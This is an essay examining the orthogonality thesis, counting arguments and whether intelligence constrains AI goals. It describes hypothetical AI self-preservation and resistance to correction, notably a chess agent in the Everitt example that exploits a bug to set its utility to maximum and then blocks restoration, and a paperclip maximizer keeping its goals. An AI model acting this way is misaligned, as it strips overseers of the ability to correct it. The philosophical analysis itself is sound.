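# The Orthogonality Thesis and the Counting Argument: Are Most Possible Goals Unlike Human Values, and What Would Follow?

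## What does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary separately, so that a very intelligent mind could in principle want almost anything, including things people find pointless or terrible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012, and it has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity.

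Writers often combine the orthogonality thesis with a counting argument. They argue that only a small share of the goals a mind could have resemble human values, so an advanced AI will probably have goals unlike ours. This is a claim about which minds people will probably build, so it requires a different kind of evidence than the thesis, which is about which minds could exist.

### Final goals and intelligence

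The orthogonality thesis claims that more or less any final goal could in principle be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist.

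A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else, as most people want money for what it buys. The orthogonality thesis covers only final goals. Instrumental goals depend on intelligence, since a more intelligent agent spots more of the useful means to its ends. Bostrom's paper pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as staying in existence.

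Bostrom's examples of final goals are deliberately odd. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay (an island in the Philippines), calculating digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as it can. The paperclip example is older than the thesis but is now the one most associated with it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces it to a paper Bostrom wrote in 2003. Bostrom uses odd examples because he thinks people misjudge AI. Every intelligent being they have met was human, and humans are a small, closely related group among the minds that could exist. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but they are much alike compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, and so would probably care about things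 like food, injury and offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This does not include wisdom or good judgment about what is worth wanting. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He will choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, which is all the thesis requires. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* likewise treats this instrumental notion of intelligence as a presupposition of the thesis. A philosopher who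 defines intelligence as requiring sensible ends may well deny that a paperclip maximizer is intelligent, but that definition doesn't change the machine's abilities. Whether those abilities could lead to better goals, for instance through knowledge of objective moral facts, is a separate dispute.

### Bostrom's own caveats

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal steers its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions rule out a few combinations of intelligence and goals, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a long defense of the thesis, grants that it is false if taken literally.

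Writers disagree about how many combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012. The essay *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares that passage with its counterpart in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which drops the word "weak" and adds a phrase about "the independence of intelligence and motivation." The essay argues that the constraints are strong, because an agent's memory and processing power put countless goals beyond its comprehension, and logic and physics keep countless others from lasting by making their pursuit self-undermining. It concludes that, strictly speaking, these qualifications defeat the thesis.

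This objection is right about the word "any", because a mind with finite memory can represent only finitely many goals and so cannot hold most conceivable ones. But the argument about AI risk requires only some simple goals that are indifferent to human values, such as "make paperclips", which would fit in any mind clever enough to be dangerous.

Bostrom adds a more consequential caveat in a footnote. He writes that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects humans, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. So from the start the thesis had no bearing on how hard the engineering would be. Bostrom is less careful in the main text, where he says the thesis implies the "independence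 of intelligence and final goals" and asserts that an AI with a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The second claim may be true, but it is about how hard such AIs are to build, and the logical possibility of building them doesn't support it.

The same paper lists ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, including two in which its goals would not be random. Both are compatible with the thesis. If competent designers build the superintelligence, it may have the goal they chose. If it starts as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may inherit human motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

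### Weaker and stronger versions

Later authors have sorted the claim by strength. The most careful sorting is in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. There the thesis begins "there exists at least one possible agent such that", and it ranges over the whole space of possible designs, so it doesn't claim that every design can have any goal. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that by construction cares only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily redirect it toward making huge diamonds out in the world, but this doesn't refute the thesis, because some other design could have that goal.

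The weakest version on Arbital is called "ultraweak". A skeptic might concede it after hearing only that the space of possible minds is enormous, since that space presumably includes a mind that wants paperclips, much as it may include one that believes 2 + 2 = 5. The skeptic could still hold that such a mind would be feeble or absurdly complicated, or would never exist in reality. The weak form adds the reason that making paperclips is a tractable goal, meaning that an agent can work out how to do it, so some possible agent works it out and acts on the answer.

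The strong form of the thesis says that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it. Suppose aliens offered humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan yields and search for plans with a high yield. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would face the same two tasks and, according to Yudkowsky's strong thesis, no others: "the agent is as tractable as the goal". On this view, the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself. The strong thesis would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only while some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, because a superintelligence making paperclips for pay would then outperform one that wanted them for their own sake. Impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even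 and odd, are not counterexamples, because nobody could achieve them for pay either.

In the comments under the entry, Yudkowsky offered a benchmark. A paperclip maximizer could be, for example, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought 99 percent confidence in such a claim was "way too high", even for 50 percent efficiency, though he would call that weaker claim "very likely". One of his worries was that systems that aim only to reproduce and spread their influence might have a basic advantage over systems that must keep their inner workings directed at some other goal. He added that if orthogonality does fail, human values seem more likely to lose out than paperclips, so a failure of the strong thesis would not necessarily be good news.

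All of these versions, even the strong one, are about what could exist and how well it would work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the thesis in nearly its strong form in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online supplement to their 2025 book. They say that pursuing a goal for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means. They add that it doesn't show how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another, since any method of growing AIs will instill some preferences more readily than others. They think today's methods favor strange and unintended preferences, but they argue for that separately.

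The independence claim is of another kind. On this reading, an agent's intelligence tells you little or nothing about which goals it probably has. In symbols, for a goal *G* and a level of intelligence *I*,

$$P(G \mid I) \approx P(G),$$

or in words, learning how intelligent the agent is leaves your probabilities for its goals about where they were. A statement like this only makes sense relative to some population of agents, or some assignment of probabilities to them. The AI systems that people will build over the next fifty years would do as a population. The bare set of all logically possible agents would not, because nothing in it says how often each one occurs.

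The thesis can therefore be true while the independence claim is false. Nearly all developers would rather not create something that kills them. If only the most capable and careful of them ever build a superintelligence, then almost every actual superintelligence might have decent goals, even though a murderous one would still be possible. Dung makes the same point about the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If Railton is right, a superintelligence would very likely be moral. Dung observes that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, even if it goes against the thesis's spirit.

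The independence claim also does not imply by itself that AI will be dangerous. Suppose that 99 percent of AI systems at every level of ability had goals that people can live with. Knowing how intelligent a system is would not help predict whether its goals were harmless, and a superintelligence picked at random would still have a 99 percent chance of being harmless. To conclude that AI will be dangerous, one also needs the premise that harmless goals are rare to begin with, which the counting argument is meant to establish.

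### From possible to likely

The fullest complaint about confusion between these versions is Cooper's (2022) Effective Altruism Forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. Cooper accuses effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and have steered a lot of money and many careers into AI safety, of a "motte and bailey" argument, in which people hold an ambitious position in ordinary conversation but retreat to a safe one when challenged. The safe position is that an unfriendly AI is possible, and a middle position is that there is a substantial chance of one. The ambitious position is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, which makes a good outcome extremely unlikely because so few motivations are compatible with human existence. Cooper thinks arguments for the safe position lend practically no support to the other two.

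Cooper partly blames the name. On a popular question-and-answer site for statistics, the favored answers explain "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated", which is the ambitious reading. The graph also misleads people. Cooper had met some who answered doubts about AI risk by describing Bostrom's two axes, as though the graph were evidence for the conclusion it illustrates. It is also unclear what the second axis would measure. Goals have no natural order from low to high, and without one it is hard to say what it would mean for them to correlate with intelligence.

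The post cites three sources as evidence that the ambitious reading had spread. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, describes a scenario in which a single AI agent far outstrips humanity and "almost certainly" has different aims. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos on AI safety, asked in a comment why anyone should expect to hit the target without a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space. The first two are weaker evidence. "Arbitrary" might mean only "unconstrained by logic", and MacAskill's sentence belongs to a scenario he associates with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book that Cooper could not remember making the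 claim or not. Miles's comment is clear evidence because it presents a counting argument as an account of the orthogonality thesis.

Cooper also ran two small polls. The first asked what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" could mean "neither strictly implies the other", which is roughly what Bostrom claimed. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had called the statistical reading "clearly false", which presumably discouraged others from choosing it. The polls show that readers can take the thesis either way, but they don't establish how common each reading is, because the few respondents were self-selected and the results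 changed with the wording. Cooper's own guess was only that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the independence reading.

Both readings are still in use. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarizes Bostrom as holding that intelligence and final goals are "largely independent". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values, whereas intelligence in living things evolved to serve survival and is full of values from the outset. That is a fair reason to expect evolved minds to share certain concerns, but it does not show that a mind without those concerns is impossible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay of April 2026, distinguishes logical possibility from empirical reality. It argues that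 among agents that arise, persist and compete, goals that favor intelligence itself have a Darwinian advantage. This is a claim about which minds will be common, and it could be correct without contradicting the weak thesis.

In fairness to the people Cooper criticizes, a bare possibility claim does have a use. It can refute the common assumption that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that it ought to be good, because one possible counterexample is enough. On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses the thesis this way, arguing that people could build a nice AI but could also botch the attempt, and that a botched AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord. Tarsney is similarly careful, writing that high intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. The thesis removes one reason for confidence that things will go well, but it doesn't establish how likely they are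 to go badly.

### Priors and measures

Putting a number on it requires two more ideas, which a die can illustrate. The first is a prior, the set of probabilities you assign to the possibilities before considering the evidence in question. Before the first roll of an ordinary die, most people would give each face a one in six chance because they have no reason to favor any face. Someone who knew the die belonged to a cheat would have a different prior.

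A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. The obvious measure for a die counts faces, and by that measure most faces, four out of six, show less than five. That alone doesn't make a roll below five likely, because the die could be loaded to land on six nine times in ten. To conclude from "most possibilities are like this" that "the outcome will probably be like this", we need some reason to think that the probabilities follow the measure. With a fair die, the reason is the symmetry of the cube and the tumbling of the throw.

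Goals are harder to count than faces, because there are infinitely many of them. An agent could want at least one paperclip, or at least two, and so on without end. Counting alone can't determine which kinds make up "most" of an infinite collection, so somebody has to choose a measure, and different choices can give different answers. Tarsney, for example, takes a finite list of *n* outcomes and treats a goal as an assignment of a number between 0 and 1 to each outcome, according to how much the agent values it. Every goal is then a point in an *n*-dimensional cube, and the size of a set of goals is its volume. For a "randomly generated" goal, he also requires that swapping the values of any two outcomes leave the probability unchanged, and that every region of the cube with some volume have some probability. He says these requirements are meant to capture ignorance about what an agent wants,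 and they do not describe how any developer produces an AI.

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general pattern. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the AI version, the space is the set of possible goals, and the Ys are human-compatible goals, meaning goals that a very powerful AI could pursue while leaving people alive and well. This is an easier standard to meet than sharing human values. An AI absorbed in some harmless study of prime numbers, for example, might meet it while sharing none of our values.

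Two separate questions remain. The first is whether the large number of possible minds or goals gives any support to the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that one suitable mind be possible. The second is whether it supports a prediction about the goals of the AI systems that people will actually build.

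## What supports the thesis, and does the number of possible minds add anything?

The better arguments for the orthogonality thesis are about how a mind could work, not how many minds are possible. They are meant to show that intelligence doesn't require a mind to have any particular final goal. Arbital ranks the arguments roughly by strength and puts the one from the size of mind space last, so this section starts with the others.

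### Hume on belief and desire

The oldest argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining leads you to take an umbrella only if you also want to stay dry. Bostrom uses Hume to answer the objection that a very intelligent machine would discover truths about what is good, and that believing these truths would make it want good things. If Hume was right, the machine could believe all these truths and still not want good things.

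Hume's claim is "far from settled", as Cooper notes, and many people think their own intelligence led them to their moral views. Bostrom does not rest the thesis on Hume's claim, and he describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. High intelligence might not require those beliefs. Or people might be able to build a system that has nothing much like human beliefs and desires but still steers toward whatever goal they gave it.

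Cooper rightly objects that each of these arguments has the form "if X, then the thesis holds", where X is open to doubt. But Bostrom needs only one of them to work. A critic has to show that the motivating beliefs always come with intelligence and outweigh every competing desire, and that both hold for every possible mind, however it is built. Nobody has shown this, though Bostrom has not shown that it is false either.

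Yudkowsky, on Arbital, starts from a different remark of Hume's, that you can't derive what *ought* to be from facts about what *is* unless the premises already include an "ought". He needs only the modest claim that people can answer some factual questions, such as "How many paperclips would this plan produce?", without settling what is better or worse. A paperclip maximizer could consist of a part that answers such questions and a mechanism that carries out whichever plan scores highest. If it took people apart for their atoms, it would have no view about the worth of human life, so there would be no mistaken view that further thought might correct.

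Yudkowsky notices a gap in this argument. An efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run and which problems deserve its time, and these decisions seem to reintroduce judgments about what is better or worse. He answers that instrumental convergence can supply these judgments. Research is worth doing if it leads to more paperclips, so the machine can do good science without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

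The loose version of this argument is that every preference has causes, so a mind with suitably different causes inside it would prefer paperclips to a cure for cancer. Arbital concedes that the same reasoning also yields a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. It therefore supports only the ultraweak thesis, which allows that the paperclip-preferring mind might be feeble or absurdly complicated. A tighter version is that preferences do not measure a property of matter, so a designer could change what a mind prefers without disturbing its predictions about matter, which is not true of changing its arithmetic. This is a reason to think a paperclip maximizer could be capable, as the weak thesis claims.

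### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong tries to give examples of such agents, beginning with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. But Armstrong points out that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI works with whatever signal it receives. He concludes that the thesis seems true in this idealized setting.

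Later work complicates both halves of that step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that standard AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward. An AIXI rewarded for each paperclip therefore pursues the reward, and would presumably get it another way if it could. They extend the theory so that the agent can have any continuous utility function. A utility function scores how well things have gone, and "continuous" means roughly that events in the very distant future barely affect the score. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function. There is often no best policy for goals that depend only on what happens in the infinitely long run. The scores still apply to the agent's record of its own actions and observations, so even the extended theory doesn't quite describe a machine whose goal is to make paperclips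 exist in the world.

The other complication is whether AIXI is, as Armstrong calls it, the "theoretically best agent" among reward maximizers. Which hypotheses count as simple depends on which universal Turing machine, an idealized computer, runs the programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also proves that an AIXI built around one machine can score close to the minimum on a standard formal measure of intelligence that uses another. This weakens the claim that AIXI is the ideal, but it doesn't support the view that intelligence favors good goals, because the defect is unrelated to the agent's goals.

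Armstrong also offers a version without AIXI. He imagines a computer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent grasp of physics, advising an obedient agent inside the universe on how to reach some measurable goal. Together they would be extremely effective at reaching any such goal.

These agents are either impossible or would take an absurd amount of resources to run, so the next step is to get from them to an AI that could exist in our world. Suppose one of these agents designed such an AI to serve the agent's own goal, using its enormous intelligence to make the AI as effective as possible. If it could succeed, the AI it designed is physically possible, even though the designer is imaginary.

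A super-agent can find the best paperclip maximizer that physics allows, but this doesn't guarantee that the best one is any good. Armstrong responds by listing what anyone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that there is some goal *G* that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also believe that a being with limitless time and intelligence, itself devoted to *G*, would fail to design such an algorithm, as would a human society with a million years and huge resources to spend on the attempt. On their view, a wealthy society strongly motivated to achieve *G* could not achieve it, and neither could any society of aliens. Nor could any training by rewards or evolutionary pressure produce an efficient agent that pursued *G*. Armstrong considers all of these "extraordinarily strong claims".

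These claims sound worse than they are. Armstrong himself says that the later ones follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so anyone with a good reason to accept the first can accept the rest too. Similarly, denying that perpetual motion machines are possible implies that a society with a million years to try would fail to build one, and physicists readily accept this. But physicists can state the law that such a machine would break, while nobody has named a goal *G* and a law that keeps intelligent agents from having it. In an earlier draft, Armstrong said that until somebody does, we can take the theoretical case as established. He also described his aim as forcing people who expect smart machines to be good to argue for that view, and the list does this well. Cooper replies that any physical law would have looked wildly improbable if someone had guessed it long before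 its discovery.

Armstrong claims less about machines that people could actually build, and says outright that his results do not "prove" the thesis for them. His main argument concerns oracles, which are superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Anyone who had an oracle could connect it to a human-level AI with goal *G*. The AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then pick the best one for *G*, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal *G*. If there are goals that no superintelligence can have, then people can never build an oracle, or can never connect one to an AI with those goals.

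Armstrong separates two ways the thesis might fail for such machines. Under Convergence, every superintelligence that people design would have one of a small set of goals. He considers this very unlikely, partly because designers who foresaw it would try to prevent it. Under Incompleteness, a weaker claim, there are some large categories of goals that no such machine could have. He admits that his arguments work less well against Incompleteness, which would be enough to contradict the thesis.

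Armstrong makes a good case for the weak thesis. But Cooper notes that the goals of actual superintelligences could still be strongly correlated, as human goals are, even if every claim on Armstrong's final list of what deniers must believe is false.

### Working for pay

Armstrong's list includes a society highly motivated to achieve *G*, and he allows threats to count as motivation. But a threatened society's final goal would be survival, with *G* only a means. To get from such a society to an agent that wants *G* for its own sake, we also need the premise that whatever one agent can do for a reward, another could do without one.

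Yudkowsky's story of aliens who pay for paperclips is meant to supply this premise. In an updated version on If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares describe a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would not get bored and switch to something more meaningful unless that also paid. So there is a way of thinking that produces a great many cubes and isn't derailed by how dull they are. They then imagine a mind with no family and no payment that has "those calculations hooked right into the action system" and takes whichever action leads to the most cubes. It might understand human ethics well enough to ace a written exam, but that knowledge would not guide its actions.

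Armstrong describes a crude way to build something similar. Human instrumental goals are far more varied than human final goals, since people will fill in forms, walk dogs, bomb villages or put sharks into tanks if they have to. His design uses this by combining the equivalent of the gunman and the threatened person in one machine. One part, the checker, monitors whether the other part, the worker, is getting the work done and punishes it if it is not. The checker doesn't have to be clever, and the worker can be any human-level AI that wants to survive. The machine as a whole then pursues whatever the checker measures.

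This argument comes closest to the strong thesis, that wanting a thing for its own sake is no harder than working out how to get it. It explains why the agent need not be stupid or self-deceived. But the rewiring step is doubtful. A person who makes cubes for money also has curiosity, caution and a habit of checking for mistakes, which came from a lifetime of wanting other things. The argument assumes that a mind could have these traits with only cubes to motivate them. Yudkowsky would say that a good cube-maker would see that the traits are useful and adopt them. That seems right for an agent that is already very intelligent, but it doesn't show that an agent could *become* that intelligent while wanting only cubes.

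A skeptic in the comments on Arbital raises a related complaint, that the argument is about how hard various goals are to *accomplish* and barely covers how hard they are to *hold*. Yudkowsky anticipated this. He writes that if a mind would find it especially difficult to keep pursuing some goal other than "be nice to all sapient life", that would count against the thesis. He intends the thesis as a factual claim, so he does not want to define the difficulty away.

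### Keeping a goal

Yudkowsky argues that a clever paperclip maximizer would keep its desire for paperclips even if it could rewrite itself. He compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would commit murders and his present self thinks murder is bad. The paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become a friend of all sentient life, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

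Bostrom makes the same argument and lists exceptions. An agent might change its final goals to win a partner's trust in a deal, or to please or spite others who care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own values, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard a part of its goals that takes up a lot of memory and rarely matters.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Gandhi's reasoning holds. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does to the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. What it chooses depends on which function it uses to score the future. Write $h_k$ for everything that has happened by step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. In simplified form, the agent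 might maximize either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k \gamma^k\, u_{\text{now}}(h_k) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_k \gamma^k\, u_k(h_k).$$

The formula on the left scores every future step by the agent's current goals, and an agent that uses it behaves like Gandhi. The formula on the right scores each step by whatever goals the agent will have by then, which rewards it for adopting goals that are easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command, instead of a move, that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Every position then gets the maximum score, and the agent's only remaining concern is to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

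They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what its modifications will do and judges the results by its current utility function. For such an agent, they prove that every optimal policy leaves its goals essentially unchanged. The utility function in the proof can be any rule that scores histories between 0 and 1, as long as the scores don't depend on the modifications themselves. In this model, then, a goal of making paperclips is as stable as a goal of helping people.

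A more recent objection is that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhyss summarizes a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that instrumental rationality tells you to take the means to the goals you have, and that someone who drops a goal never breaks this rule because the goal is gone by the time the neglect begins. In a discussion of the summary, a critic replies with a version of one of the paper's own examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. According to the paper, she is at no point irrational, but the critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a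 blue wall and is choosing to go without one.

The critic seems right about anyone who wants the *wall to be blue*, as opposed to wanting to satisfy whatever goals she happens to have at the time. The two formulas above separate the same two attitudes. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether the critic is right. The paper's claim is only that an agent may drop its goal without being irrational, not that it must. A paperclip maximizer that kept its goal wouldn't be irrational by that standard either.

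The Gandhi argument has a more serious limit, which the skeptic on Arbital points out. It implies that agents will *try* to keep their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. It assumes a capable agent that already has the goal and explains why the goal would last. So it answers one objection to the thesis, but other arguments are needed to show that such an agent can exist.

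For the agent itself, Yudkowsky points to research on "tiling agents", which are formal designs for agents that can reason about themselves and pass their goals on to their successors. As of early 2017, the best of these needed computing time that grew roughly as a double exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. Under a rule like $2^{2^n}$, a statement of size 10 would already take about $10^{308}$ steps, which is far too many to run in practice. But the designs leave the choice of utility function open. Anyone who thinks that only benevolent minds can be efficient has to explain why researchers could find the enormous speedups needed for "protect sapient life" but not for "make paperclips". This is a good challenge, though Christiano, whose doubts concern efficiency, thinks that arguments about unbounded agents are no evidence about it.

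### The size of mind space

Some arguments do appeal to the number of possible minds, such as Bostrom's picture of humanity as a tight cluster in a vast space. In an earlier essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky complained that people ask what "AIs" will want as if AIs were a natural class. He compared the term to a single name for everything that is not a duck. He wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than you resemble a petunia, since you and the petunia at least share some molecular machinery.

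He then estimated that there are about two to the trillionth power possible minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that *all* of them have some property has that many chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* has it has as many chances to be true. The Arbital entry on the thesis repeats the argument for minds a million bits wide, with $2^{1,000,000}$ chances, and Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats it for a billion yes-or-no design choices. The three versions use spaces of vastly different sizes but reach the same conclusion, which suggests that the argument depends little on the size.

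A short calculation shows what the size can and cannot do. Suppose each of *N* designs independently has a small probability *p* of being a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer. The probability that at least one of them is comes to

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With *N* at $2^{1,000,000}$, which is about $10^{301,030}$, *p* could be as tiny as one in $10^{300,000}$ and we could still be practically certain of finding one. But the calculation assumes that the designs fail independently, each for its own reasons. Skeptics of the thesis suspect a common reason, something about intelligence that rules out such a goal everywhere. In that case *p* is zero for every design, and no *N* is large enough to help. If you think there is a probability *q* that some such general obstacle exists, then the chance that at least one mind fits the description is

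$$(1-q)\left(1-(1-p)^N\right),$$

which can never exceed $1-q$. Someone who starts out 40 percent confident in a general obstacle should stay at least 40 percent doubtful, however many minds there are. To lower *q*, you need an argument about intelligence or goals, such as Hume's or Armstrong's.

The Arbital entry says the argument from the size of mind space supports the ultraweak thesis "at best", because it would equally support the possibility of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5.

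The skeptic in the comments gives an example closer to goals, an agent with circular preferences that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. The size of mind space is as much evidence for powerful agents of this kind as for powerful paperclip maximizers, yet we expect that such a mind could not achieve much. According to the skeptic, arguing for orthogonality in this way is like claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations "because there are so many integers". There are infinitely many integers, yet every one above 1 has exactly one prime factorization. The skeptic adds that mind design space is vast "but not arbitrary", and that there may well be theorems showing that great intelligence restricts an agent's goals.

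Yudkowsky's essay limits the claim to "almost any kind of logically consistent property". This limit answers the integer example but doesn't settle whether a paperclip maximizer is possible, because someone who thinks intelligence rules out such goals is claiming that combining the two is inconsistent, or at least impossible in some other way.

Yudkowsky concedes most of the skeptic's objection. He agrees that the argument would prove far too much, including the possibility of circular preferences, if it were taken as settling the case. He uses it to break people's habit of picturing AI as a strange tribe across the river and asking what such a tribe would want. The case for the thesis has to rest on the later arguments, starting with Gandhi's pill. The skeptic was only partly satisfied, granting that it is unreasonable to think every AI must end up with the same goal but denying that this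 is the only alternative to orthogonality.

The argument can support the modest claim Yudkowsky uses it for, though Cooper sees evidence on both sides even of that claim. If intelligence has only ever come from one source, a different source might give it different properties, or it might be that no other source can produce it.

### A hundred designs

The claims "some mind wants paperclips" and "most minds want something strange" are logically independent, as a small example can show. But the mind-space argument also makes it easy to infer the second from the first.

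A toy example has only 100 possible designs for minds and ten possible final goals. Only one goal resembles human values; the other nine include making paperclips, counting sand, surviving and gaining knowledge. A design is capable if it is as intelligent as you like. The orthogonality thesis is then that each goal has at least one capable design, and the majority claim is that most capable designs have goals unlike ours. In the first arrangement below, 91 designs have the human-like goal and each other goal has one design. In the rest, every goal has ten designs, but for some goals none of the ten is capable.

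| Which designs are capable | Capable, with a goal like ours | Capable, with other goals | Thesis | Majority claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, with 91 sharing the human-like goal | 91 | 9 | True | False |
| Only those that want human-like things, survival or knowledge | 10 | 20 | False | True |
| All 100, with ten for each goal | 10 | 90 | True | True |
| Only those with the human-like goal | 10 | 0 | False | False |

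In the first row, a capable mind could have any goal on the list, including maximizing paperclips, but one picked at random would very probably want what we want. In the second row, intelligence rules out seven of the ten goals, so the thesis fails badly, but two thirds of the capable minds still want something other than what we want. Refuting the orthogonality thesis would therefore not be enough to show that AI is safe.

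The first row also shows that what is true of most *goals* may not be true of most *minds*. Nine of the ten goals are unlike ours, but only nine of the hundred minds have them. We can't tell from any of these proportions which of the hundred designs somebody will build.

Arbital's entry suggests that because mind space is wide, we may be able to find an unusual design that lacks a property we dislike, even if most designs have it. If anything, this counts against the majority claim. It is the same "at least one" reasoning, applied to finding a safe AI, and it works equally well for good and bad designs.

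The number of possible designs hardly matters to the orthogonality thesis itself. A single design that was clearly both capable and devoted to paperclips would show that the thesis holds for that goal, even if no other mind were possible. Without such a design, or some general reason to expect one, another $2^{1,000,000}$ candidates would only give us more designs to check.

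## Could high intelligence rule out some goals?

Critics of the orthogonality thesis have proposed several reasons why a highly intelligent agent could not have just any goal. Some think it would discover what is right and act on it. Others think a strange goal would slow an agent down, lose out in competition, or change as the agent learned more about the world. According to Dung, critics need to show either that an agent must have certain final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities, or that those abilities inevitably produce the goals.

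### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Morality itself might restrain a superintelligence, but only if objective moral truths exist (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. If all three conditions held, a paperclip maximizer that became intelligent enough would give up its goal, unless filling the world with paperclips was morally right.

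Writers on AI sometimes call the last of these assumptions "moral internalism", but philosophers usually use that name for the weaker view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, so it leaves open whether every intelligent being makes such judgments. Arbital notes the difference and coins "universalist moral internalism" for the view that what is right must motivate anything that understands it. Unfinished notes lower in the same entry omit "universalist" and say that orthogonality directly contradicts moral internalism. A commenter objected that ordinary internalism is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and recalled that Hume was an internalist.

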